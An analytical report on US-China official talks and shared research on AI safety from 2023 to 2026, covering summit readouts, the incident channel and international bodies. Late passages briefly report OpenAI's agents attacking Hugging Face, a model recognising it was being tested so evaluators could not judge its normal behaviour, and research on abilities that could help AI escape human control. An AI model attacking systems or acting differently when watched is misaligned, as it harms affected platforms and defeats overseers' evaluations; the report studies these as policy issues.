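Between November 2023 and early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments held one confirmed meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Their presidents also discussed AI at five summits, and officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026. Most of the evidence on these talks comes from readouts (governments' published summaries of a meeting) and from what officials told reporters.

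A commitment is hardest to deny later when it appears in both governments' texts. If it appears in only one, the other government may have rejected it, or accepted it but preferred not to publicize it. Remarks to the press are even weaker evidence, because a minister can describe an understanding in words the other side never saw.

| Meeting | In both governments' texts | In one government's text only | In remarks to the press only |
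|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | The governments will hold talks on AI | US: the talks should address risks and improve safety | – |
| Geneva, May 2024 | The delegations exchanged views on AI risks and how to manage them | US: concern about misuse of AI, including by China. China: a leading role for the UN, and a protest against US restrictions | Chinese delegates dismissed fears of runaway AI |
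| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | US: care in developing military AI | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China: the governments will hold talks on AI | US: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with another exchange due in or by November, and an incident channel | US: the name "super intelligence" | US: Trump's reluctance to add guardrails |
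| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions | China: AI always under human control | US: "joint guardrails," and a human involved in every major military operation |

### Woodside, November 2023

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) presents the talks as a way to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas of cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs, but gives no purpose for them and does not mention risk or safety. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions hurt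 China's legitimate interests.

American officials could therefore prepare for a meeting about dangerous AI systems while Chinese officials prepared for one about AI's place in the whole relationship, including chips. But the omission in the Chinese text does not prove that Beijing was indifferent to safety. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a news report, describes Xi and his foreign minister as apparently serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies.

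### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met on May 14, 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center as the leaders of the American side. Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

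One common explanation for the meagre results is that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who cared mainly about export controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the stall on the mismatch between political and technical delegates, and recommend that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

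The delegation lists only partly support this explanation. China's delegation included officials from its science ministry, its industry and information technology ministry and its internet regulator. Chhabra and Center were technology policy officials, not engineers. The US delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, so the Chinese delegates could raise the chip controls with the department that administers them.

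According to an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, titled *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance had only a supporting role in the talks. Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one way to steady relations with Washington, as it had with talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks.

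Both governments said their delegations discussed AI's risks and how to manage them. In its readout, the United States also said it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC," which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. In its readout, translated by Geopolitechs, China called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement and announced no joint project.

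Four people who attended gave a harsher account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, saying that the Americans arrived with high hopes and the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Neither readout mentions loss of control, so they can't confirm or refute this account, but it does fit Ryan Hass's description of the talks as "shambolic." Geopolitechs is more generous and considers it a meaningful step that the two governments could discuss AI safety calmly at all. But the meeting was meant to prepare the way for others, and no second one followed for more than two years.

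### Lima, November 2024: the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both governments' readouts, which share a nearly identical sentence. In the American version, the two leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," while the Chinese version uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed." In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before.

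This is the two governments' best-documented commitment on AI, but it is narrow. The sentence does not mention AI, although it appears in the passage about AI in both texts. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not limit the systems that inform that decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision, even though the mistake came from the machine. The statement also includes no way to check whether either country complies.

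The commitment probably required little change from either government, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It matters more as a precedent, because two rivals publicly agreed on a sentence about military technology in the last weeks of an American administration.

The rest of the two texts follows the pattern of Woodside. Both mention international cooperation and AI "for good." Only the American text refers to addressing AI's risks and improving its safety, or calls for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner."

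### More than two years without talks

The two governments at one point agreed to a second round of the Geneva dialogue, according to an earlier article in Geopolitechs, but it did not take place. Many people expected Donald Trump to restart the talks after he returned to office in January 2025, but his administration was lukewarm, according to Geopolitechs, and negotiations about AI centered on chips and computing power instead. In September 2026 a scholar writing for Tsinghua CISS confirmed that there had been no official AI dialogue since May 2024. The consultations that September came 28 months after the Geneva dialogue.

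### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to resume talks on AI, but at first only China announced it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17 covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in response to a question at a regular briefing that the presidents had agreed to government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried his answer as official news.

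American confirmation came only in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking." He described a protocol on best practices that would keep non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups, from getting the most powerful models. Trump was less definite when asked on Fox News whether the countries would agree on guardrails, answering, "That could be." He added that guardrails were hard to propose between competitors, but that he wanted some.

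In 2023 both governments announced the talks, but only Washington mentioned safety. In 2026 the Chinese announcement still did not mention risk. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Bessent's remarks had a clear safety purpose but did not commit China to anything.

### What prompted the revival

The governments did not explain in any of the official texts why they resumed talks after so long. Bessent came closest. In the CNBC interview he said that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were becoming more powerful very quickly, and singled out the "step function jump" of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. A criminal group with such a model could attack banks or hospitals in either country, which would benefit neither government. This danger is more immediate than the runaway AI that Chinese delegates reportedly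 dismissed in Geneva, and officials can understand it without a theory about future AI.

Bessent also said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead, which he called it "of utmost importance" to keep (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This explanation suits an administration that wants both talks and dominance, so it needs corroboration from Chinese sources.

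Chinese experts had been asking for official talks for months before the summit. AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at a leading state academy, called for them to be revived, and that in Munich the next month, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Just before the summit, the official newspaper People's Daily described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and as a challenge the two countries shared. Some of the experts may have worried about falling behind, but the reason they gave was the risk from AI.

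The diplomatic calendar probably helped too. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes a November speech in which Bessent noted that the two presidents had never before met so often in one year. They planned four meetings in 2026 and needed something to announce at each. Officials chose AI because of the new models, and a dialogue on it takes little effort and commits nobody to a policy.

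Keeping models from non-state actors requires different measures in the two countries. The strongest American models run on their makers' own servers, so a company can cut off a suspicious customer. Many leading Chinese models have published weights, which anyone who has downloaded them can keep using, so a serious protocol would have to deal with open models. MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the talks to technical exchange on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability, and to exclude open-source policy, export controls and access to American models. That would make the meetings easier to hold, but it would also exclude the main way a terrorist could obtain a capable Chinese model.

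### Washington, September 2026

Officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, much the same words both governments had used about the Geneva talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States in 2024, but in 2026 AI came up alongside trade, and the Treasury secretary was the main American spokesman on AI.

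At the White House on September 24, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and this time each published the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost phrase by phrase and describe the dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits." This was the first time a Chinese text on a bilateral AI meeting listed discussing risks as a purpose of future talks.

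The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, a small remaining difference that could confuse readers. In AI research, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general because the president dislikes the name "artificial intelligence," so the American title does not limit the talks to future systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government's own English text still says "AI."

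The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," while Beijing promised it "in November." Both statements refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests officials counted the September consultations as the first.

China's later comments, reported on September 28 in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), were broader than the joint wording. Beijing still presents the dialogue as a way to develop AI as well as make it safer, which leaves room to bring up chips in the talks.

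### Did the November round take place?

On November 10, Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the government dialogue on AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command." The committee's unofficial dialogue had recommended talks on testing methods a year earlier, although many other people had proposed the same thing by then. There is no clear public evidence that the committee's recommendation influenced the official talks.

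A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as due. The presidents then met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. Bessent described the meeting the next day, and Reuters' report of his account mentions an understanding between the presidents but no session of the dialogue.

Officials may have met quietly alongside the summit, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. A technical meeting on model testing would be more useful, but nobody has published a date, agenda or participant list for one. The AI passages of the September texts do not name the head of the dialogue on either side. Bessent has spoken for it most often in Washington. China's Foreign Ministry announced the talks in May but does not necessarily lead them.

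### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but little is publicly known about how it would work. Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes noted on November 17 that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The statements also did not set a threshold for a serious incident.

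Suppose a Chinese company finds that one of its AI agents has broken into an American hospital's network. A working channel would need answers to several practical questions:

- Must the company tell Beijing, and how quickly?
- Does the break-in count as serious at once, or only if it harms patients?
- Which office in Washington takes the message at three in the morning?
- What must the warning contain, and can the Americans ask for the agent's records?
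- Does a prompt warning protect China from retaliation?

The last question affects whether anyone would use the channel. A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may reveal what its models can do. If it expects punishment, it has a reason to wait until the other side finds out. The agreement would be most valuable when a victim might mistake an accident for an attack, because both governments then benefit from an early explanation.

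As of early December 2026, the evidence shows only that the two governments have agreed to create the channel. Some headlines compared it to a nuclear hotline, which is premature because a hotline needs equipment and people on duty, and neither government has announced either. Officials may have settled these details in private. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could give the AI channel a model to copy.

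### Shenzhen, November 2026

Claims about the Shenzhen meeting were stronger than those about the September summit but had less support. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said the presidents agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a page on a news aggregator, presents this as an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails," a firmer commitment. According to Thorbecke, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," close to what Xi had urged in September.

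Bessent went further on November 20, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

Bessent's own accounts of the agreement differ in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, first quotes him on "any military decisions." Later in the same interview, he spoke only of launching a "major military operation." Under the narrower version, a drone that selected and destroyed a single truck without human approval might not violate the agreement.

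The word "involved" is just as open to interpretation. It could describe an officer who examines every target before a strike or one who approves 500 targets from a computer's list with a single signature. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump and probably did not invent the exchange. His account also fits China's general statements about human control. But after Lima, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons within a day or so. If Beijing had accepted a wider rule on military AI, it could have published that too. Until it does, the Shenzhen understanding is an American official's description of a conversation. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which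 would give them an early chance to put it in writing.

### Chips in exchange for safety

China has objected to American technology restrictions since the first AI agreement at Woodside. Some analysts therefore see a possible bargain in which the United States sells China better chips and China accepts limits on dangerous AI. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, wants Washington to consider loosening its chip export controls in return for a safety pact.

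MacCarthy and Schonander take the opposite view and would keep export controls off the agenda. They want a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation. They worry that if the two governments link safety to chips, engineers will be unable to compare ways of testing models until trade officials settle a much harder dispute. The concern has some basis, since Chinese delegates used part of the Geneva meeting to protest against the controls. But Chinese officials could still raise chips even if the United States left them off the agenda.

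Anthropic has argued in a policy memo for both tighter controls and deeper safety engagement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology quoted by Domino Theory, replied that Anthropic had not explained in the memo how the engagement would survive the diplomatic damage. He thinks presenting Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying makes technical dialogue "harder, not easier."

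If Beijing wants safety cooperation for its own sake, Washington need not offer concessions to get it. The nuclear statement is evidence that Beijing does, because China agreed to it although neither readout records any concession on chips. In the American readout, Biden repeated that he would keep restricting advanced technology. But China gave up very little by agreeing to the statement. Limits on training or releasing powerful models would require it to give up much more, and Beijing might well want something in return.

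A bargain would also be hard to enforce. China could use chips for years after delivery, while inspectors would struggle to check how a laboratory had trained its models. Washington could deliver the chips in stages and stop if China broke the agreement, but that would still require a way to detect violations, and the two governments have not agreed on one.

The value of the American offer is also uncertain. According to Bessent, the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under license is the H200, which he called second-tier. He said China has ordered few of them as it builds its own chips. He has a reason to play down the effect of the controls, but if he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would achieve little. A serious offer would have to include better chips such as Nvidia's B30A, which Washington has refused to release.

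On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on November 19. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that same day, so the tighter controls did not stop the presidents from talking. Triolo's warning was about technical dialogue, however, and nobody has confirmed the technical round that both governments had promised for that month.

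## Shared documents and memberships: joint safety research and international bodies

During the two years when the American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI, experts from both countries put their names to several of the same AI safety documents. Author lists and membership lists show who took part and whether they represented a government. These lists are more reliable evidence than participants' recollections, but they don't show how much work each person did.

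### How many safety papers are joint

There appears to be no published count of joint US-China papers on AI safety. The closest figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2 percent of all AI research. Of these, 30 percent had an author at an American institution and 12 percent had one at a Chinese institution. The Observatory does not report how many had both.

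Still, at most 12 percent of the articles, about 5,400 in six years, could be joint, and the real number is probably far lower. If safety also made up 2 percent of the 46,000 joint AI papers in the Observatory's data for a decade, there would be roughly 90 joint safety papers a year. Even that may be too high, because Chinese institutions are less active in AI safety than in other AI research, at least in English.

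The Observatory defines safety broadly. Its earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, includes work on algorithmic fairness, explaining models' decisions, and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). A joint paper on gender bias would therefore count, although it has little to do with the dangers that diplomats discuss. The American share fell from 40 to 30 percent between the two analyses. The analyses overlap in five of their six years, so a change in the underlying records probably explains part of the drop.

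The easiest joint safety publications to find are about policy. China Focus cites two from Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment. One, from August 2024, is about how scientists from many countries should assess AI's risks. The other, from March 2025, also involved Oxford University and treats AI safety as a global public good, something that benefits every country whether or not it paid for it. Neither is an experiment, and China Focus cites no joint evaluations, in which an American and a Chinese laboratory run the same tests on the same model and compare results. Such an evaluation would be better evidence of shared technical work.

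### What the China Focus essay counts

The China Focus essay, a runner-up in a 2026 student contest at UC San Diego, claims that cooperation on AI governance research intensified. As evidence, it lists meetings, institutions and names rather than counting papers: 12 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, five sessions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026, and 88 contributors to a document written in Singapore.

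The essay also does not compare two periods, so it is good evidence that contact continued but does not establish that it increased. Much of the activity began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At least three of the five scientists' sessions took place before then, and Brookings and Tsinghua published their first glossaries in August 2024.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore document allows a better test, because the Singapore government organized the same exercise in 2025 and 2026. A small committee drafts a list of the technical problems in AI safety that most need research. More than 100 people then discuss the draft at a conference and send comments, and the committee keeps the points with broad support.

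| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Leading American developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| US federal agencies | None | None |

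The 2025 figures come from the contributor list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures from the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The largest change is the arrival of Chinese companies. Huawei's contributor took part two months after NeurIPS briefly barred the company's researchers. One of the three lead writers in 2026 came from Concordia AI, whereas no Chinese contributor helped coordinate the writing in 2025.

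These lists support the China Focus claim better than the essay's own evidence does, though only for one series of conferences. The 2026 contributors include two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body with direct ties to the Chinese government, but nobody from a comparable American body. The 2025 contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities," so even those who worked for governments spoke only for themselves.

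The 2026 text is more technically detailed than anything the two governments have published together. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, hard-to-reverse ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and clear limits on abilities that could help a system escape human control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of this work without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety.

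Whether joint safety research would help a rival depends on the subject, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A method for checking whether a laboratory has kept a promise gives a rival little advantage, but a difficult test of a model's hacking ability could help a rival train a model that is better at hacking. The consensus also does not specify who will do the research, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could each follow it without working together.

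### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have a more formal role in the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI that grew out of the first AI safety summit in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts. The UK government's membership list for the report, updated in July 2025, includes Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences nominated by China, and Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer nominated by the United States.

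The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It lists China among the countries with a nominee, but no longer lists the United States. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that Washington had declined to back it.

Americans still did much of the work. At least ten of the writers belonged to American universities or think tanks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. Only one writer, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, worked for a Chinese organization, and no Chinese company appears among the reviewers. China took part mainly through its government's nominee and a few senior academics, including the Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who were senior advisers.

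A nomination is a weak commitment because the panel gives only technical feedback, the writers have full control of the text, and no government has to accept the findings. But the report does reach policy debates in China. AI Safety in China reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state-linked think tank, cited it just before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, in an essay arguing that the two countries must lead on managing AI's risks.

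The United Nations now has a scientific panel of its own, with 40 members who serve until February 2029. IISD, a Canadian research institute, lists two members each from China and the United States. One of the Chinese members is Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business (Fudan University, 2026). The panel published its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they feared that doing so would politicize the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

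### Summits and institutes

The record of official texts is more mixed than the usual account of an American withdrawal suggests.

| Date | Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | US-drafted UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
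| July 2024 | China-drafted UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused to sign | Signed |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed | Signed |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a founding member | Founder and host |
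| September 2026 | G20 innovation ministers' statement | Joined | Joined |

The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration recognized that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research and risk assessment, according to China Daily. The United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, but their priorities differed. The American resolution was mainly about making AI systems safe and trustworthy, while the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build and use AI. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026) still presents the Chinese resolution as a founding step in China's AI diplomacy. Neither resolution is binding, and a government can co-sponsor both without changing its policy.

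Trump's return changed what Washington was willing to sign. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. At the New Delhi summit a year later, American officials accepted a declaration but mainly promoted sales of American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced new export financing and a branch of the Peace Corps that would help other countries use AI.

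The international network of safety institutes was the most promising place for technical cooperation between governments, because its members test models rather than negotiate texts. China has never had an obvious institute to represent it there. In February 2025, researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a national AI safety association, which China Focus calls the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The association also includes two bodies with direct government ties. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute.

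The association gives foreigners someone to talk to, but it is a poor match for its American counterpart. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of a government agency. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the agreements with the last three cover testing before release. The association, a coalition of universities and research bodies, would find it harder to promise another government access to unreleased models, or to keep the results confidential. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

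### Two rival groups of countries

China's main institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and the organization's aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair."

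Xinhua reported that by November 9, 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would now work to get the organization running, with a focus on practical help for developing countries. WAICO was therefore still being set up in late 2026, and its stated priority was access to AI rather than limits on dangerous systems.

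Those two aims can conflict. In September 2026 Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) interprets this as a criticism of American chip controls. Many WAICO members would probably oppose any safety agreement that restricted open models, because those models are often their cheapest route to advanced AI.

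The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. A consultant quoted in Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026) called WAICO China's answer to it. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning partner countries that they could lose access to the American coalition if they joined a competing one. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* adds that the department had not yet sent the letter and that the draft mentions neither China nor WAICO. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so it would have to choose immediately if Washington carried out the threat.

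The United States still takes part in some international forums with China. It stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, but sent a White House adviser to the first session in July 2026. In September 2026, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that dealt more with innovation and workforce training than with safety. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) credits the statement to American leadership.

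American officials object mainly to international bodies setting rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In June, a State Department official took a narrower position, opposing global standards but seeing value in coordination on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on fits that position because it would deal with particular events without creating common rules.

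### Learning from each other without contact

Developers in the two countries also learn about each other's safety work from what they publish. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In Seoul in 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising to publish a framework. A Chinese engineer can read Anthropic's framework and copy a useful test without asking anyone.

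The second part of the 2026 Singapore Consensus applies this method to AI agents, systems that act on their own. It compares official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union with companies' practices, and draws ten principles from them. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Another is that humans must be able to interrupt an agent.

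Researchers can learn more from models than from documents, but access is uneven. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their closed models in China. An American laboratory can download a leading open Chinese model, retrain it and test it for dangerous abilities, while a Chinese laboratory can do this only with the less advanced models that American companies release.

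Open models can help with security as well as research. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models. According to Roytburg, its chief executive told the Security Council that the models' safeguards blocked the work, so his staff used an open Chinese model instead. But access to a model also lets others copy abilities that its developer wants to keep to itself. American companies accuse Chinese companies of copying their models by training on the models' answers, an accusation Beijing denies. The dispute gives American companies a reason to refuse Chinese researchers wider access, even for safety tests.

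None of this is coordination, which requires each side to change its behavior because of what it expects the other to do. Suppose an American laboratory retrains a newly released Chinese model and finds that it can now help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory can publish a warning, and the developer may filter the training data for its next model, but the first model is already on thousands of computers and nobody can recall it. If the two laboratories had agreed on the test and a limit beforehand, the developer could have run the test before release and kept the weights private.

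Such an agreement would need a test that both countries accept. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University quoted by AI Safety in China, says China would reject compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US." Washington opposes letting international bodies define them. The remaining option is for American and Chinese specialists to write the test together, which the official dialogue would have to arrange.

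Even with a common test, the results would be hard to check. An outsider can read a company's safety limit but cannot see whether its staff applied it, and the company can change the limit at any time. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 said so often that it was being tested that Apollo could not tell from the results how it would behave in normal use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore prioritizes research on hardware that would let a company or government prove it had kept a promise without revealing its secrets.

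## Comparison of cases: why some channels survived and others did not

Of the ten channels below, some survived, some failed and several shrank without closing. Legal exposure is a rough judgment of how likely a participant is to lose a visa or a grant, or to break sanctions law. The military phone line in the last row is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel, though it does not concern AI.

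| Channel | In 2021 | In late 2026 | Who pays | Legal exposure | Subject | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint university research | Falling in science overall, rising slightly in AI | Continues at a low level | Grants, universities, companies | High | All of AI | Laboratories in both countries |
| AI conferences | Open, mostly online | Open, after the NeurIPS dispute | Fees, sponsors, employers | Medium | AI research | Many countries |
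| Student exchange | 317,299 Chinese in the US, 382 Americans in China | About 254,000 and under 2,000 | Families, universities, governments | High | All fields | Both countries |
| Science agreement | In force | In force, but narrower | Government agencies | Low | Basic research | Both countries |
| Track 2 dialogues on AI | Few, meeting by video | More numerous | Mainly foundations | Low | Military AI, misuse, loss of control | Third countries, some in China |
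| 2024 government talks | Not yet begun | Stopped after one meeting | Governments | Low | AI risks, US restrictions | Geneva |
| 2026 government talks | Not yet begun | Agreed, with no confirmed technical round | Governments | Low | AI risks and benefits | Summits, trade consultations |
| Safety institute network | Not yet begun | Active, but China was not a founder | Member governments | Low | Testing models | Member countries |
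| Shared scientific reports | Not yet begun | Active, with less US government support | Sponsoring governments | Low | Evidence, research priorities | Online and at meetings |
| Defense Telephone Link | In place | Unanswered in 2023, current use unclear | The two militaries | Low | Military crises | Phone line |

None of the channels that existed in 2021 had closed for good by late 2026. The clearest failure is the government dialogue that began and stopped in 2024.

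### Legal risk, money and meeting places

Legal risk explains much of why some of the older channels held up better than others. Joint research and student exchange carry the most risk for participants, and both weakened. Track 2 meetings carry less, because a Chinese delegate can attend one in Munich without an American visa, and an American delegate from a think tank usually has no federal research grant to lose.

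Exposure to legal restrictions does not fully explain which channels survived. Conferences expose researchers to visa and sanctions rules, yet they continued because thousands of people in both countries need them to publish. The 2024 government talks did not survive, although their participants had little exposure because they were officials doing their jobs.

Track 2 delegates also face some risk. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks for meetings that experts can attend without worrying that doing so will make future travel harder or hurt their employers. Xiao helps run the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, so the request suggests that participants have these worries even in a well-established channel.

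Private funding explains less about which channels survived. Foundation money protects the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue from budget fights in Congress, but student exchange shrank even though families pay for much of it. The science agreement survived although governments fund the work done under it.

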